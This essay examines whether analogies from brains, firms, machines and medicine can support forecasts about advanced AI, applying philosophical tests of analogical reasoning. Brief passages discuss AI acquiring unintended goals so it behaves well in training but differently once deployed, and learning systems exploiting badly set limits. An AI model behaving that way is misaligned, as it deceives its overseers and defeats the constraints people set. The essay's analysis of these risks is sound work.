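Yudkowsky accepted some analogies. Someone who has crossed one river on a fallen log can reasonably try another log at the next river, and mathematicians can get good ideas from analogies because they can then prove them. He thought analogies become less reliable as the systems get more complex and as people understand less about how the system the analogy draws on works, and both conditions apply to brains. He also argued that a single internal difference can cancel any number of similarities, since changing one bit of a program's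 input can change its entire output. That is true of programs in general but less convincing for brains, because nearly all people learn to talk even though no two have identical wiring.

Some readers replied that this amounts to advice to use better analogies, based on how a system works rather than how it looks. That seems right, and it makes the task of the specimen's defenders harder but not impossible. Neural networks have since succeeded, but that alone doesn't show that they succeeded because they resemble brains.

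Even a resemblance in a relevant feature may exist because engineers put it there. Čevora (2019) argues this in *The relationship between Biological and Artificial Intelligence*, where he discusses a study by Umut Güçlü and Marcel van Gerven that compared an image-recognition network with the human brain as both processed the same pictures. Both worked hierarchically, combining small patterns into larger ones. Neuroscientists had long described vision this way, and Čevora regards the network as a mathematical version of their description. He therefore concludes that the similarity "reflects a design decision, not an emergent property".

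A network modelled on the brain can't show that brains and AI arrive at the same structure independently, because its designers copied that structure from the brain. Mixture-of-experts models can't show it either, since developers choose their divisions in advance. Kashtan and Alon's circuits are better evidence because nobody designed the modules into them.

Čevora argues that brain-like behaviour would be evidence of a deeper relationship if it appeared in a system that nobody had designed to show it. He thinks most of the undesigned properties of networks are evidence against one. AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go, played 4.9 million games in 36 hours, which he equates to about 559 years of non-stop play at human speed. In one experiment, people learned a video game faster than networks did. When the researchers swapped the game's textures, so that the sky might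 look like the ground, people could no longer make sense of it, while the networks learned it about as quickly as before.

His objection is strongest where engineers specified the feature, but they usually specify less than he implies. They choose how many layers a network has and how the layers connect, while training determines what each unit responds to, so some of the likeness could still be a discovery rather than a product of design.

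Engineers have also tried copying many features of the brain, and only some helped. Čevora reports that AI gained no advantage from more detailed models of neurons or from networks that communicate in separate pulses, as neurons do. He accepts that parallel and hierarchical processing contributed to the success of neural networks. A copied feature that keeps proving useful may suit problems that brains and AI both have to solve, even though AI did not arrive at it independently.

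He also argues that similar abilities do not require similar structure. With enough units, an artificial network can approximate any function, but so can polynomials, which look nothing like brains. Advanced AI could therefore match human abilities without having a human-like architecture. But the number of units required may be impractically large, as Poggio's comparison of shallow and deep networks showed, so structure may matter a great deal when resources are limited.

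### Differences that could be decisive

The birth canal limits the size of a baby's head, and therefore its brain. The energy the body gets from food also limits the brain, and what a person has learned is lost when they die. AI developers, by contrast, can keep adding computers and can copy a trained network exactly, as often as they like.

How much these differences matter depends on the conclusion. The birth canal is critical when predicting how large AI systems will become from the size of human brains, but it has little bearing on whether those systems will have modules. The ability to copy AI is critical for some inferences from firms. Companies divide up work partly because no employee can learn every job. If a company could copy one employee who had learned them all, it would have less need for specialists. AI's lack of a metabolism matters less than it may seem to, because developers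 have to pay for electricity, so energy is scarce for AI too. To refute an analogy, a sceptic has to show that the inference depends on the differences between the two systems.

A dispute about human evolution shows how much can depend on one difference. Yudkowsky himself has used human evolution to make a forecast about AI. Humans and chimpanzees separated recently in evolutionary terms, yet humans have become far more successful, which he attributes to intelligence. If evolution had been improving intelligence all along, there must have been a jump near the end, and AI could jump in the same way. His forecast contradicts the specimen's forecast of gradual improvement.

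Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replies that natural selection favoured intelligence only weakly until late in human evolution. The growth in human abilities looks continuous if it is measured from when that pressure became strong. Developers try to make AI more useful at every stage, so he expects no similar late start. Others answer that human success came largely from culture. Our ancestors may have accumulated abilities that had little effect until people learned enough from each other, and AI might also have unused potential of this kind. Settling the dispute would require knowing when the selection pressures changed and how much of human success came from individual intelligence, and neither is well established.

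Bryson, who used a software agent to argue for modular design, raises a moral objection. In *Engineering and Responsibility* (2025), she rejects talk of humans and AI "co-evolving". She dislikes biological metaphors for systems that people engineer, because engineers are responsible for what they build in a way that nobody is responsible for evolution. This is compatible with her earlier claim that evolution and programmers face similar search problems, since two processes can face the same difficulty even if someone is responsible for only one of them.

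Her point also affects forecasts, although she doesn't present it as one about their accuracy. No one chose how the human brain is organised, but people are choosing how to build AI. If regulators required systems they could inspect part by part, and developers complied, the specimen's conclusion would come true for a reason unrelated to brains.

On the other hand, developers do not engineer AI the way they engineer most software. Ajeya Cotra, who studies risks from AI, contrasts it with Google Maps, which programmers planned and then wrote as code. Developers of neural networks design the training process, but training produces the weights, and nobody chooses most of them. AI therefore differs from an evolved brain in one respect and from an ordinary machine in another, so neither is clearly the right source for an analogy.

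In a 2026 lecture published by Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, the philosopher Philipp Koralus makes the broader claim that AI "has become independent of cognitive science". When he began graduate school, many researchers expected understanding the mind to help them build AI. By the end of his PhD, they had turned to neuroscience. He thinks the hope that neuroscience would help has been receding too, because engineers got further with networks of simple neuron-like units once they stopped trying to think of them as brains. He allows that useful analogies may return.

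Koralus describes how engineers work, which does not tell us what their products are like inside. Someone who has never seen a fish might still design a streamlined boat. If engineers have stopped borrowing from brains, Čevora's explanation cannot account for new similarities. Finding brain-like organisation in recent systems would then be stronger evidence of a shared cause than the same finding was in 2019.

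### Comparisons chosen to suit the conclusion

Matthew Barnett, who writes about AI forecasting, argued in 2024 that people should largely stop using analogies as arguments about AI risk. He collected ten examples, including comparisons of AI to an alien species, nuclear weapons, an engineered virus and a sorcerer's apprentice. In his view, such comparisons establish almost nothing about how AI works but give listeners the impression that the speaker has a specific and credible model of it.

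Barnett also thinks people choose analogies for effect. Cotra had mentioned a comparison between training AI and raising a lion cub or a baby chimpanzee, which may be charming when young but could attack its owner as an adult. Barnett asked why she had not chosen a golden retriever, which would leave a very different impression. The chimpanzee example shows only that careful upbringing can fail, not that it probably will. He added that developers train AI to behave well, which is closer to breeding dogs than to taking an animal from the wild.

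One critic replied that retrievers are the more cherry-picked example, because people have domesticated only a tiny minority of species and domesticating each one took a long time. The reply is reasonable, but it also supports Barnett's complaint, because both animals resemble AI in some ways and nobody has shown which resemblance should count for more.

Barnett's most detailed example is the argument that training could give AI unintended goals, as evolution did with humans. The worry is that a system will behave well in training and differently once people use it. Barnett cites the AI researcher Quintin Pope, who points out that human history doesn't match this sequence. The analogy would require training a system in one environment and then moving the same system to another, but modern people spend their whole lives learning in the modern environment. Pope therefore regards ancient and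 modern humans as two separate training runs, which would naturally produce different behaviour.

Barnett suggests that learning within a human lifetime is an equally good comparison. Critics answer that people inherit genes shaped mostly by older environments, and that these genes are the most fixed part of a person. On this view, lifetime learning resembles the lighter adjustments that developers make to a model after its main training. The disagreement is about what corresponds to a network's weights. Pope's objection succeeds if the connections in a person's brain do, but the original analogy keeps much of its force if genes largely determine what people want.

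Barnett makes an exception for comparisons that serve as data. If someone gathers every relevant case, including the unhelpful ones, the share with a given outcome provides a base rate, a starting estimate of how common that outcome is. The specimen's brains, firms and machines were chosen as examples of modular systems, so they can't show what proportion of complex systems are modular. A fair collection would also include cases without clear modules, such as the ribosome and the circuits that Kashtan and Alon evolved toward a fixed goal.

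There are many AI analogies to choose from. Matthijs Maas lists 55 in *AI is Like…*, an Institute for Law & AI survey of how such comparisons affect law and policy, and describes what each one brings to policymakers' attention. The examples below include brains and bureaucracies, which are close to two of the specimen's sources.

| AI compared to | What the comparison emphasises |
|---|---|
| A brain | Ideas from neuroscience, with a risk of reading human traits into AI |
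| Markets, bureaucracies and democracies | Bias, control, and whether AI serves the people it acts for |
| A complex adaptive system | Unpredictable behaviour, critical thresholds and accidents |
| An ordinary IT product | Product safety and procurement rules |
| An alien | Incomprehensibility and deception |

The third row poses a problem for the specimen, which infers from complex systems that people will be able to inspect AI and that it will improve gradually. Policymakers who think of AI as a complex adaptive system will instead expect surprises. The same broad family of sources supports both expectations, depending on which of its features one picks.

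Lawsuits give the clearest examples of people choosing comparisons to suit a conclusion. Maas describes artists who sued the makers of image generators and called the programs collage tools that store compressed copies of pictures. Others replied that a generator is more like an inspector who takes every possible measurement of an artwork, which would suggest that training either falls outside copyright law or counts as fair use. But each comparison contains a factual claim that courts can examine, such as whether the generators store copies. An analogy chosen out of self-interest needs checking, but it may still be right.

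Maas thinks a metaphor cannot really be wrong, only more or less suitable for a purpose. He doesn't argue against analogies, but he wants people to ask which features a comparison highlights, which it hides and what other comparisons they could have chosen. This approach is sensible for framing a policy debate, but forecasters need a stricter one because a forecast can turn out to be false.

### Whether comparisons steer judgement

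Barnett's worry that analogies plant false pictures in people's minds is partly a claim about psychology, and the best-known experiments on the subject concern crime. In Thibodeau and Boroditsky's *Metaphors We Think With* (2011), people read a short report about rising crime in an invented city and then suggested what the city should do. Some versions of the report began by calling crime a beast and others a virus. Most readers favoured tougher enforcement either way, but more did so after reading about a beast.

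According to National Geographic's *Is Crime a Virus or a Beast?*, 56% of those who read the version of a report that described crime as a virus favoured enforcement and 44% favoured social reform. When the researchers asked readers what in the text had influenced them most, the vast majority pointed to the crime statistics, and only 3% mentioned the metaphor. A single word was enough to produce an effect at the start of the report but had none at the end, which suggests that the metaphor works by influencing how people read what follows.

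*When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?* (Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers, 2014) describes four experiments, with 253, 259, 252 and 1,026 people, that failed to find the effect. The researchers added a neutral version, which called crime a problem, and versions that left out other metaphors, such as "defense systems have weakened". Participants ranked five policies, and the researchers counted how many of each person's top two involved enforcement. In the largest experiment, the average count was 1.05 for the beast version, 1.09 for the virus version and 1.10 for the neutral version. In the two experiments that also measured opinions beforehand, reading the report increased support for enforcement under every version. The average rose from 1.16 to 1.44 in the Netherlands and from 0.75 to 1.15 in the United States.

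The original researchers, Thibodeau and Boroditsky, blamed this failure largely on one of the five policies, neighbourhood watch programmes. In *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape* (2015), they asked people to rate each policy from 0 (reform) to 100 (enforcement). Neighbourhood watches scored 37 in 2014, down from 59 in their earlier study. They also combined data from a new experiment with data from the largest of the failed ones. When they counted neighbourhood watches as reform, 34.0% of the beast group and 29.6% of the virus group chose enforcement. When they counted them as enforcement, as they had before, the virus metaphor seemed to make people tougher on crime. A result that reverses when researchers reclassify one answer is weak evidence, even if they have a good reason to reclassify it.

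Their other new experiment, with 521 participants, avoided the problem by offering only two policies, more police patrols or better education. In the beast group, 61.0% chose patrols, compared with 53.4% in the virus group. That difference of 7.6 percentage points only just reached statistical significance, and the gap between Republicans and Democrats was much larger, at about 22 points. Across the new experiments and the largest of the failed ones, people who had forgotten the metaphor were as likely to follow it as those who remembered it.

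So a metaphor can probably shift some opinions slightly without people noticing. None of these experiments concerned AI, and they measured which policies people preferred, not how they expected crime to change. An AI researcher who defends an analogy at length also gives readers far more to object to than a single word in a newspaper-style report does. The experiments are a reason to be cautious about vivid labels, especially on topics where people have few settled views, but they do not show that analogies have misled AI forecasters.

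### Forecasting from today's AI

Barnett recommends detailed arguments about AI itself instead of analogies. Simply extending trends from 2024, he expects AI systems to share many of our concepts because they learn from human data, to take on roles made for people, and to improve incrementally under growing oversight. He doesn't present this picture as an argument. Critics noticed that it brings to mind children growing up in a community, which is another analogy.

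They also replied, more seriously, that extending current trends is itself an inference from similar systems. Today's models resemble advanced AI more than chimpanzees or aliens do, but that resemblance can make forecasters overconfident. A comparison with aliens at least reminds people how little they know.

In his paper, Čevora rejected inferences from brains and judged the prospects of AI partly from the networks of 2019. He thought the largest barrier to progress was their inability to combine learned information to answer unfamiliar questions, such as how a crocodile would do in a steeplechase, though he allowed that the ability might not have arrived yet. Language models now routinely handle such questions, so the networks of 2019 were a poor guide to whether AI would gain this ability.

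If all forecasts about advanced AI involve some comparison, sceptics need a standard for good ones. One proposal is to judge each comparison by the specific point it supports, because two things can be alike in the respect that matters and different in almost every other. Another is to compare it with the strongest rival analogy and explain why the differences favour one over the other. Base rates need similar care, since AI could be grouped with new technologies, new species or new weapons, and the resulting estimates may differ widely. A forecaster can try several groups and see how much the estimate changes.

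Engines and today's neural networks are the obvious analogies for predicting whether people will be able to inspect advanced AI part by part. Mechanics can inspect an engine this way partly because an engineer gave each component a purpose. Training a network doesn't tell developers what each unit is for. Today's networks are therefore the better basis for this prediction, provided that developers keep building AI in the same way.

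## The case that an analogy needs a shared cause

A third group of writers accepts an inference from brains or firms to AI only if someone has shown that the same cause acts on both. The idea is old. Aristotle thought that the sea and sweat are both salty because whatever grows or forms naturally leaves an earthy residue, much as fire leaves ash. He was wrong about the sea, but because he had named a cause, other people could check whether it operated there.

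Philosophers have since proposed several tests for telling good analogies from bad ones. Paul Bartha reviews the main ones in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. He devised one of them himself, so his judgments of the others call for some caution.

### Counting similarities and matching relations

The simplest way to test an analogy is to count similarities and differences. John Stuart Mill held that if two things agree in nine of their ten known properties, the probability that they will agree in any other is 0.9, provided we know a good deal about both. In Hesse's table, the specimen argument has three similarities and two differences, so Mill's rule gives a 60% chance that advanced AI will be modular. If a defender adds that brains, firms and AI all store information and all make mistakes, the figure rises to five in seven, or 71%, though nobody has learned anything new about AI.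 Defenders will look for more similarities and critics for more differences, so neither list is a fair sample.

Some similarities also have no bearing on the conclusion. The philosopher Peter Achinstein pointed out that "has the same colour as", applied to swans, has the same logical properties as "is congruent with" (the same length as), applied to line segments. Every swan or segment matches itself, if one matches another then the second matches the first, and two that both match a third match each other. But the fact that swans of the same colour often gather in groups is no reason to conclude that line segments of the same length probably do.

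The psychologist Dedre Gentner proposed a stricter test in 1983. She argued that analogies concern relations rather than separate features, and that the best ones match whole systems of connected relations. When people compare an atom to the solar system, the sun's color hardly matters. It matters more that small bodies circle a large one in both, and still more that an attraction causes the circling, because the causal link connects two relations, attraction and circling. Gentner called this connectedness systematicity, and she and her colleagues wrote a program that looks for the most systematic match between two descriptions.

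Gentner's test gives the wrong answer about life on Mars. Researchers have found microbes in frozen Antarctic lakes, which suggests that simple organisms might live on Mars. Mars is very cold today but was probably warmer 3.5 billion years ago, so Antarctica matches present-day Mars more systematically than it matches ancient Mars. By her test, the microbes are therefore better evidence of life on Mars now than of life there in the past. But cold makes life harder, so the extra match ought to lower the estimated chance of life there now.

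The same mistake is possible with AI. Suppose that adjusting many connections at once tends to blur the boundaries between modules. If brains and AI both learn that way, the similarity makes the analogy closer but gives us less reason to expect AI to be modular.

### Causal links and critical differences

Hesse required the relations within the source to be causal. If one feature of the source doesn't help produce another, finding the first in the target is no reason to expect the second. She also required that there be no compelling prior reason to deny that the same kind of cause could operate in the target. The first requirement rules out the argument about swans, because the logic of "same colour" doesn't cause swans to gather.

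Requiring a shared cause also rules out some good arguments. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve features that lightning shares with laboratory electricity, including colour, a crooked path, noise and the power to melt metals. Metal points attract electricity in the laboratory, so he thought they would probably attract lightning, and he called for an experiment. He was right, although he knew only that the twelve features and the attraction occurred together and knew of no causal link between them.

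Hesse's other main condition was that the target must not lack anything essential to the source, by which she meant, roughly, anything closely involved in the causes at work. Physicists had learned much about how heat spreads by treating it as a fluid. The total amount of a fluid stays the same, but they later found that heat can turn into work and work into heat. By Hesse's condition, this discovery made the analogy unacceptable. The condition is weak because it doesn't consider what the analogy is used to predict. The discovery undermines a prediction about the total heat in a steam engine, but it barely affects a prediction about how heat spreads along an iron bar.

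A causal link in the source of an analogy supports the inference only if the same cause also operates in the target. The philosopher John Norton makes this point in *The Material Theory of Induction*, where he discusses an old logic textbook that accepted analogies whenever the shared feature causes the inferred one. The moon has depressions that look like the seas on Earth. On Earth, water collects in depressions and forms seas, but the moon's depressions contain no water, so it would be wrong to infer that they are seas.

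Bartha's own test requires a clearly stated link in the source between the known similarities and the further feature, and no known critical disanalogy. The link can be a cause, but it can also be a strong correlation or a mathematical proof, so Franklin's argument can pass.

Bartha illustrates the test with geometry. Of all rectangles with the same perimeter, the square has the largest area. Does the cube have the largest volume of all boxes with the same surface area? Rectangles and boxes differ in many ways, so Bartha looks at what the proof for rectangles uses. One proof runs as follows. If the perimeter is 20, the sides are 5 + d and 5 − d, and the area is

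(5 + d)(5 − d) = 25 − d²

which is largest when d is zero and the sides are equal. The proof depends on the two sides having a fixed sum, because two numbers with a fixed sum have the largest product when they are equal. Boxes have something similar. Let p, q and r be the areas of a box's three different faces. A fixed surface area fixes the sum of p, q and r, and the volume is √(pqr). It is therefore reasonable to guess that the volume is largest when the three faces are equal, which makes the box a cube. The guess is correct. The number of dimensions is a difference between the two problems, but not a critical one.

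This test has a serious drawback for advanced AI. It rejects an analogy only when there is a known critical difference, and the less people know about the target, the fewer differences they will know of. Mill thought ignorance should count against an analogy, and he rejected Reid's argument about inhabited planets because people knew so little about those planets. The drawback matters less because Bartha claims only that a conclusion which passes his test deserves investigation.

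### Determination rules and local facts

In 1987 T. R. Davies and S. Russell described a kind of analogy that is as certain as deduction. It needs a determination rule, which lists everything that the feature in question depends on:

Q = F(P₁, …, Pₘ)

For example, the value of a used car to a particular buyer (Q) might depend only on its year, make, mileage, condition, colour and accident history (P₁ to P₆). If one car is worth £6,000 to her and another matches it on all six points, the second must also be worth £6,000, even if she doesn't know the formula F. She still needs the first car's value, because knowing which features matter doesn't give her a price.

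People seldom have such a rule when they most need an analogy. In 1934 the pharmacologist Schaumann was looking for drugs to treat spasms. One of his compounds, meperidine, made mice curve their tails into an S, which he had seen only with morphine. He guessed that it might relieve pain as morphine does, and tests on animals and then on people confirmed this. He had no complete list of what makes a drug relieve pain. Researchers test drugs on animals partly because they lack such lists and want to catch effects that no theory predicts.

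Norton argues that no general rule of the form "things alike in some ways are alike in others" justifies an analogy. In his view, each sound analogy depends on a particular fact that covers both systems, which he calls the fact of the analogy, and people have to establish that fact by investigation.

His best example is Galileo's discovery of mountains on the moon. Through his telescope, Galileo saw points of light in the dark part of the moon, just ahead of the advancing sunlight. On Earth, the rising sun lights mountain peaks before it reaches the valleys. The fact that covers both cases is that light casts shadows in the same way on the Earth and the moon. Galileo could even estimate the mountains' height. If the moon's radius is R and a peak of height h first catches the light at a distance d beyond the edge of the sunlit part, then

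(R + h)² = R² + d²

The moon's radius is about 1,737 kilometres, so a peak that lights up 100 kilometres beyond the edge must be about 2.9 kilometres high.

The inferences about seas and mountains both go from the Earth to the moon, but only the one about mountains succeeds. Light behaves the same way in both places, but only the Earth has seas. So it makes little sense to ask whether the moon is enough like the Earth, or whether AI is enough like a brain, without saying which feature one wants to infer.

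Norton's account works less well when people use an analogy to discover the common fact. Some nineteenth-century physicists thought that atoms give off light of particular colours much as a tuning fork gives off sound of a particular pitch, and they searched the colours for the patterns that vibrating objects produce. They hoped to find out whether atoms vibrate like tuning forks, so they couldn't start from that fact. Quantum mechanics later explained the colours quite differently. AI forecasters are in a similar position if they want to learn from brains whether AI will become modular for the same reasons.

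### Worth investigating or probably true

Some of these tests assess how probable a conclusion is, and others assess only whether it deserves investigation. Mill thought that every resemblance we don't know to be irrelevant makes the conclusion a little more probable. Others treat an analogy as a way to pick out a few ideas worth investigating from the many that are possible. In 1769 Joseph Priestley noted that a charged hollow sphere exerts no electrical influence inside itself, just as a hollow sphere of uniform density exerts no gravity inside itself. He suggested that electrical force might therefore weaken with the square of distance, as gravity does. His comparison was a reason to test that law before many others that also fitted the evidence, but it did not provide a figure for the law's probability.

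There is also a technical reason to doubt that an analogy can raise a probability. In the standard theory of evidence, which takes its name from Thomas Bayes, evidence E supports a hypothesis H if

Pr(H | E and K) > Pr(H | K)

where K is everything one already knows. Someone who already knows that brains are modular has that fact in K. Adding it again as E changes nothing, so the two sides are equal. If she thought yesterday that there was a 40% chance of modular AI, she can't raise it to 60% today merely because she has drawn up a table of similarities. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen argued that anyone who follows a rule for raising probabilities without new evidence can end up accepting a set of bets that is certain to lose money.

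One answer is that analogies help people choose a starting probability, especially for a new idea that has none yet. Another is that people can reasonably revise their starting probability when they notice something they had overlooked, though no rule determines by how much. Either way, experiments can provide new evidence, which the analogy alone cannot. The simulations in which penalizing connections produced modular networks did this, at least for small networks.

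How much support an analogy needs depends on the decision. A laboratory can reasonably spend a week on a design that has a one-in-twenty chance of working, but a government could not reasonably approve a dangerous system that inspectors have only a one-in-twenty chance of understanding.

### The specimen under each test

The table applies each test to the specimen's two inferences as they stand. "Passes" means only that the argument meets the test, not that the conclusion is true.

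| Test | From other systems to modular AI | From modular AI to gradual improvement and inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Counting similarities | Passes, with a score that depends on who writes the list | Passes in the same way |
| Gentner's systematicity | Passes if one words it as a chain of causes | Passes if one words it as a chain of causes |
| Hesse's causal condition | Passes in part, because simulations link costly connections to modules | Passes in part, because separate parts help mechanics inspect engines |
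| Hesse's ban on essential differences | Fails if it relies on costly connections, which ordinary training lacks | Fails if it relies on engines, whose parts have a purpose that an engineer chose |
| Bartha's two requirements | Fails, because the specimen states no link | Fails, because the specimen states no link |
| Davies and Russell's determination rules | Fails, because nobody can list everything that modularity depends on | Fails, because nobody has such a list for improvement or inspection |
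| Norton's local facts | Fails until someone establishes a fact that covers both | Fails until someone establishes a fact that covers both |

The specimen argument does best on the counting and systematicity tests, which bad arguments also pass. It fails the determination test, but that counts less against it because Schaumann's successful guess about meperidine fails too. Bartha's test is the most useful because it shows what the argument's defenders have to add.

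They could add, for instance, that using only part of a network at a time saves computation, which is why developers build mixture-of-experts models. The inference to structure would then meet Bartha's requirements. But its conclusion would be narrower than the original, because it would cover how developers divide a network, not whether each part ends up with its own task. It would therefore give little support to the claim that people will be able to inspect AI part by part.

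### The link each source needs

Brains, firms and machines each need their own causal link, and the likeliest candidates differ. In brains, long connections use energy and space, which favours groups of neurons with mostly short, internal connections. People in firms can follow only so much at once, so firms divide the work and give managers summaries. Engineers build machines from separate parts so they can repair or replace one without disturbing the others.

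| Source | Proposed cause of modules | Evidence in the source | Has anyone shown that it acts on AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brains | Cost of wiring | Fairly good, from studies of nervous systems and from simulations | Not in ordinary training, though researchers can add a penalty for long connections |
| Firms | Limited attention | Plausible, but mostly from general observation | Not inside networks, where a unit can take input from the whole layer before it |
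| Machines | Ease of repair | Good, since engineers choose modular designs partly for this reason | Probably for whole products, but not for the weights inside a network |

Wiring cost has the best experimental support of the three, but also the clearest disanalogy. Developers might add the missing wiring penalty to make networks cheaper to run or easier to understand, but the forecast would then depend on what developers want, and brains provide no evidence about that.

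The people who build AI do have limited attention, but the way people divide their work doesn't determine how many parts their product has. The three founders of a small company may each know everything about the business and still sell a product with hundreds of separate parts.

Ease of repair is the most promising link for products that combine a language model with other software. Engineers can replace a broken search tool without changing the model. But when the model makes mistakes, developers usually train it further, which can change weights throughout the network.

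Advanced AI might still have modules. Demands that vary independently of each other might produce them, as they did in the simulations of changing goals. But anyone who defends the analogy on that basis needs to show that this cause operates in AI training. The pressure to limit wiring in brains doesn't support that claim.

### Reasoning from machine learning to economies

In *Learning from Learning Machines*, LaCroix and Bengio (2020) state an analogy clearly enough for a reader to test it. They reason from machine learning to economic entities such as companies, the opposite direction from the specimen. For tasks that people perform by intuition, they argue, systems that are given a goal and left to learn do better than systems that follow explicit rules written by developers. They conclude that economies may also do better with broad principles and human judgement than with long lists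 of precise regulations.

LaCroix and Bengio do state a link in the source of their analogy. A common kind of deep network computes a function made of many linear pieces, and one could in principle write each piece as a rule. But the number of pieces can grow exponentially with the number of layers, so a short list of rules can't reproduce what such a network has learned. They think moral judgement is equally hard to reduce to rules.

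Their best candidate for a shared cause is optimisation under constraints. A learning system optimises for reward within limits its designers set, and a company optimises for profit within the law. Suppose a factory earns £3 for every tonne it makes and the law allows 100 tonnes. Its most profitable output is then 100 tonnes, the legal limit. If that limit is slightly too high, the factory will do harm while obeying the law. A learning system will exploit a badly set limit for the same reason, which doesn't depend on what either system is made of.

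The mathematical result behind this example holds reliably only for certain problems, such as those where the profit and the limits are linear. If each extra tonne earned less than the one before and profit peaked at 60 tonnes, the factory would stop there, well short of the limit. LaCroix and Bengio accept that the result isn't general. They add that large corporations lobby to relax laws, which suggests those laws reduce their profits.

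This shared cause supports the claim that explicit limits tend to cause problems in both systems, but it doesn't establish LaCroix and Bengio's conclusion that broad principles would work better. A network learns from a huge number of examples, and the training process measures its errors on them. A regulator who applies a principle such as "act for the common good" sees far fewer cases and often can't tell which decisions were mistakes. LaCroix and Bengio rely on human judgement to make up for this, and people do learn a great deal about right and wrong before they become regulators. The critical question for their analogy is whether that learning is enough.

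They don't examine this difference or any other. They assess their argument with the commonsense guidelines in Bartha's encyclopedia article, for example that more similarities strengthen an analogy and more differences weaken it. They call the argument strong, yet they acknowledge that they have listed no negative analogy, so they have no differences to weigh against it.

They also report an analogy from firms to AI, as part of the specimen does. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield (2019) compared the goals designers give AI systems to employment contracts. An employer can't write a contract that covers every situation, because there are too many and she can't foresee them all. AI designers have the same difficulty for the same reason, so they too should expect gaps between what they specify and what they want.

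Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also identified a critical difference between contracts and AI, which prevents a simple transfer from one to the other. Law and culture fill the gaps in a contract. If an employee is told to empty a storeroom quickly, he knows he shouldn't throw the stock out of the window, even if his contract doesn't say so. An AI system doesn't automatically have that background, so they concluded that designers will have to build tools that let it take account of what a community considers wrong.

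### Reasoning from medicine to machine learning

Ratti and Zuchowski (2026), in *What Can Artificial Intelligence Learn from Medicine?*, claim less for their analogy. They distinguish between predictive analogies, which people use to infer a property of the target, and generative analogies, which give them a way to investigate it. Their example of a generative analogy comes from the physicist George Gamow. After James Watson and Francis Crick published their model of DNA in 1953, Gamow treated the relation between DNA and proteins as a problem of translating between a four-letter code, for the bases in DNA, and a twenty-letter code, for the amino acids that make up proteins. His comparison led scientists to propose coding schemes and test them on computers.

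Ratti and Zuchowski apply this idea to a comparison that the philosopher Alex John London made in 2019. London argued that medicine and machine learning share three properties. Both often rely on associations, such as that between taking a drug and getting better. Both often lack a theory to explain those associations, and the process that connects cause and effect is often opaque. Medicine can still find out which drugs work, using methods such as randomised trials, which assign treatments by chance. Perhaps developers can test AI similarly without first understanding its inner workings.

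Ratti and Zuchowski take from medicine a strategy to try on AI, not a prediction that randomised trials will establish whether AI systems are reliable. They argue that the three shared properties don't imply that trials work, even in medicine, where people learned from experience that trials can manage the risks. Whether trials can do the same for AI is a separate question.

Medical researchers test a drug together with its conditions of use, because a molecule alone isn't a treatment. They have to find out the dose, the timing, which patients benefit and which outcomes to expect. A doctor can then check whether a new patient fits those conditions. Ratti and Zuchowski propose a similar record for AI systems, covering how developers built a system and with what data, how well it performs and for whom, and how people are supposed to use it.

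Three failures show what such a record might catch:

- Systems for detecting COVID-19 in chest X-rays relied on irrelevant differences between sets of images, such as how the patients were positioned.
- Another system seemed to identify cancers from traces of microbes with 95% to 100% accuracy. Later researchers found that its data contained human DNA mislabelled as microbial, and that some of the microbes it picked out had never turned up in humans.
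- A third system ranked pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk. They had often survived because doctors treated them intensively, so the ranking was dangerous as a guide to who needed treatment.

These cases make the proposal sensible, but they are weak evidence that it works, because Ratti and Zuchowski chose them after other researchers had found the errors. A better test would be to have developers keep such records for new systems, and then compare the number of failures found this way with the number found by other methods.

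A generative analogy can also fail. In the 1860s Lord Kelvin argued that atoms are vortices, like smoke rings in a fluid. The methods for studying vortices proved unfruitful for atoms, apparently because atoms have an inner structure that such methods can't reach. Ratti and Zuchowski say that documented failures are rare because scientists usually drop an unsuccessful approach without writing much about it. The historical record therefore overrepresents successes, so nobody can use it to estimate how often such analogies succeed.

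The specimen is much easier to defend as a generative analogy. Neurologists learn about the brain by studying injuries to it, which suggests studying neural networks by ablation. The analogy gives researchers a good reason to try ablation, but it doesn't justify promising a regulator that ablation will succeed on advanced AI.

### Whether Norton's view leaves any usable criteria

In *Norton's material theory of analogy*, Bartha (2020) agrees with Norton that no universal formula separates good analogies from bad ones. But he objects that Norton's alternative covers too few cases, because the fact meant to justify an analogy is often what people are trying to discover, as with the physicists and their tuning forks. If they had already established that fact, they would hardly need the analogy. In his encyclopedia article, Bartha concludes more harshly that Norton's view leaves no useful criteria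 for most analogical arguments.

Norton can reply that his view does offer guidance, because it implies that people should investigate the two systems instead of refining the rules of analogy. He notes that logicians can state exactly which deductive arguments are valid, while the rules for analogies always need vague words such as "relevant" or "essential". He takes this as a sign that there are no precise rules to find. He also thinks Bartha's test leads to an endless task, because Bartha allows several kinds of link, including explanations and correlations, and a complete set of rules would have to specify what makes each kind good.

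Bartha answers that he never meant to provide a complete logic. He imagines an advocate presenting an analogy to a polite but sceptical critic, who asks what the link is and whether any known difference breaks it. Those questions can expose a bad argument even if no formula settles every case. He also finds Norton inconsistent, because Norton accepts that particular fields can have their own formal rules for other kinds of evidence but allows none for analogies.

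The geometry example favours Bartha, since his questions show why the guess about boxes is reasonable even for someone who has never seen a proof. But Norton's view fits the moon example better, because only facts about light and water separate the good inference from the bad one. In practice, the two give a forecaster similar advice. The forecaster can use Bartha's questions to identify the fact that matters, and Norton's view explains why answering them requires evidence about the target.

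Another possibility is to develop criteria for a single field. Archaeologists who interpret ancient rock art by comparing it with the art of living peoples have learned to ask, for example, how stable a cultural trait is and how closely it depends on the environment. They developed these questions over decades of argument about which comparisons had misled them.

People who forecast AI have had much less time to learn from their mistakes, but they could start with similar questions. Does the proposed cause act on the weights, the developers or the finished product? Does the feature appear in networks that different teams trained in different ways? Does it become stronger or weaker as networks grow? Researchers can answer all of these questions with existing systems.

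## Inferring the behaviour of a system nobody can yet observe

Nobody can yet examine advanced AI to check whether the causes that produce modules in brains or machines will operate in it. Physicists have a similar problem with black holes. Some experiment on fluids and cold gases whose equations match those for a black hole, and philosophers have argued for about a decade over whether the results are evidence about black holes at all.

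### Black holes and their laboratory imitations

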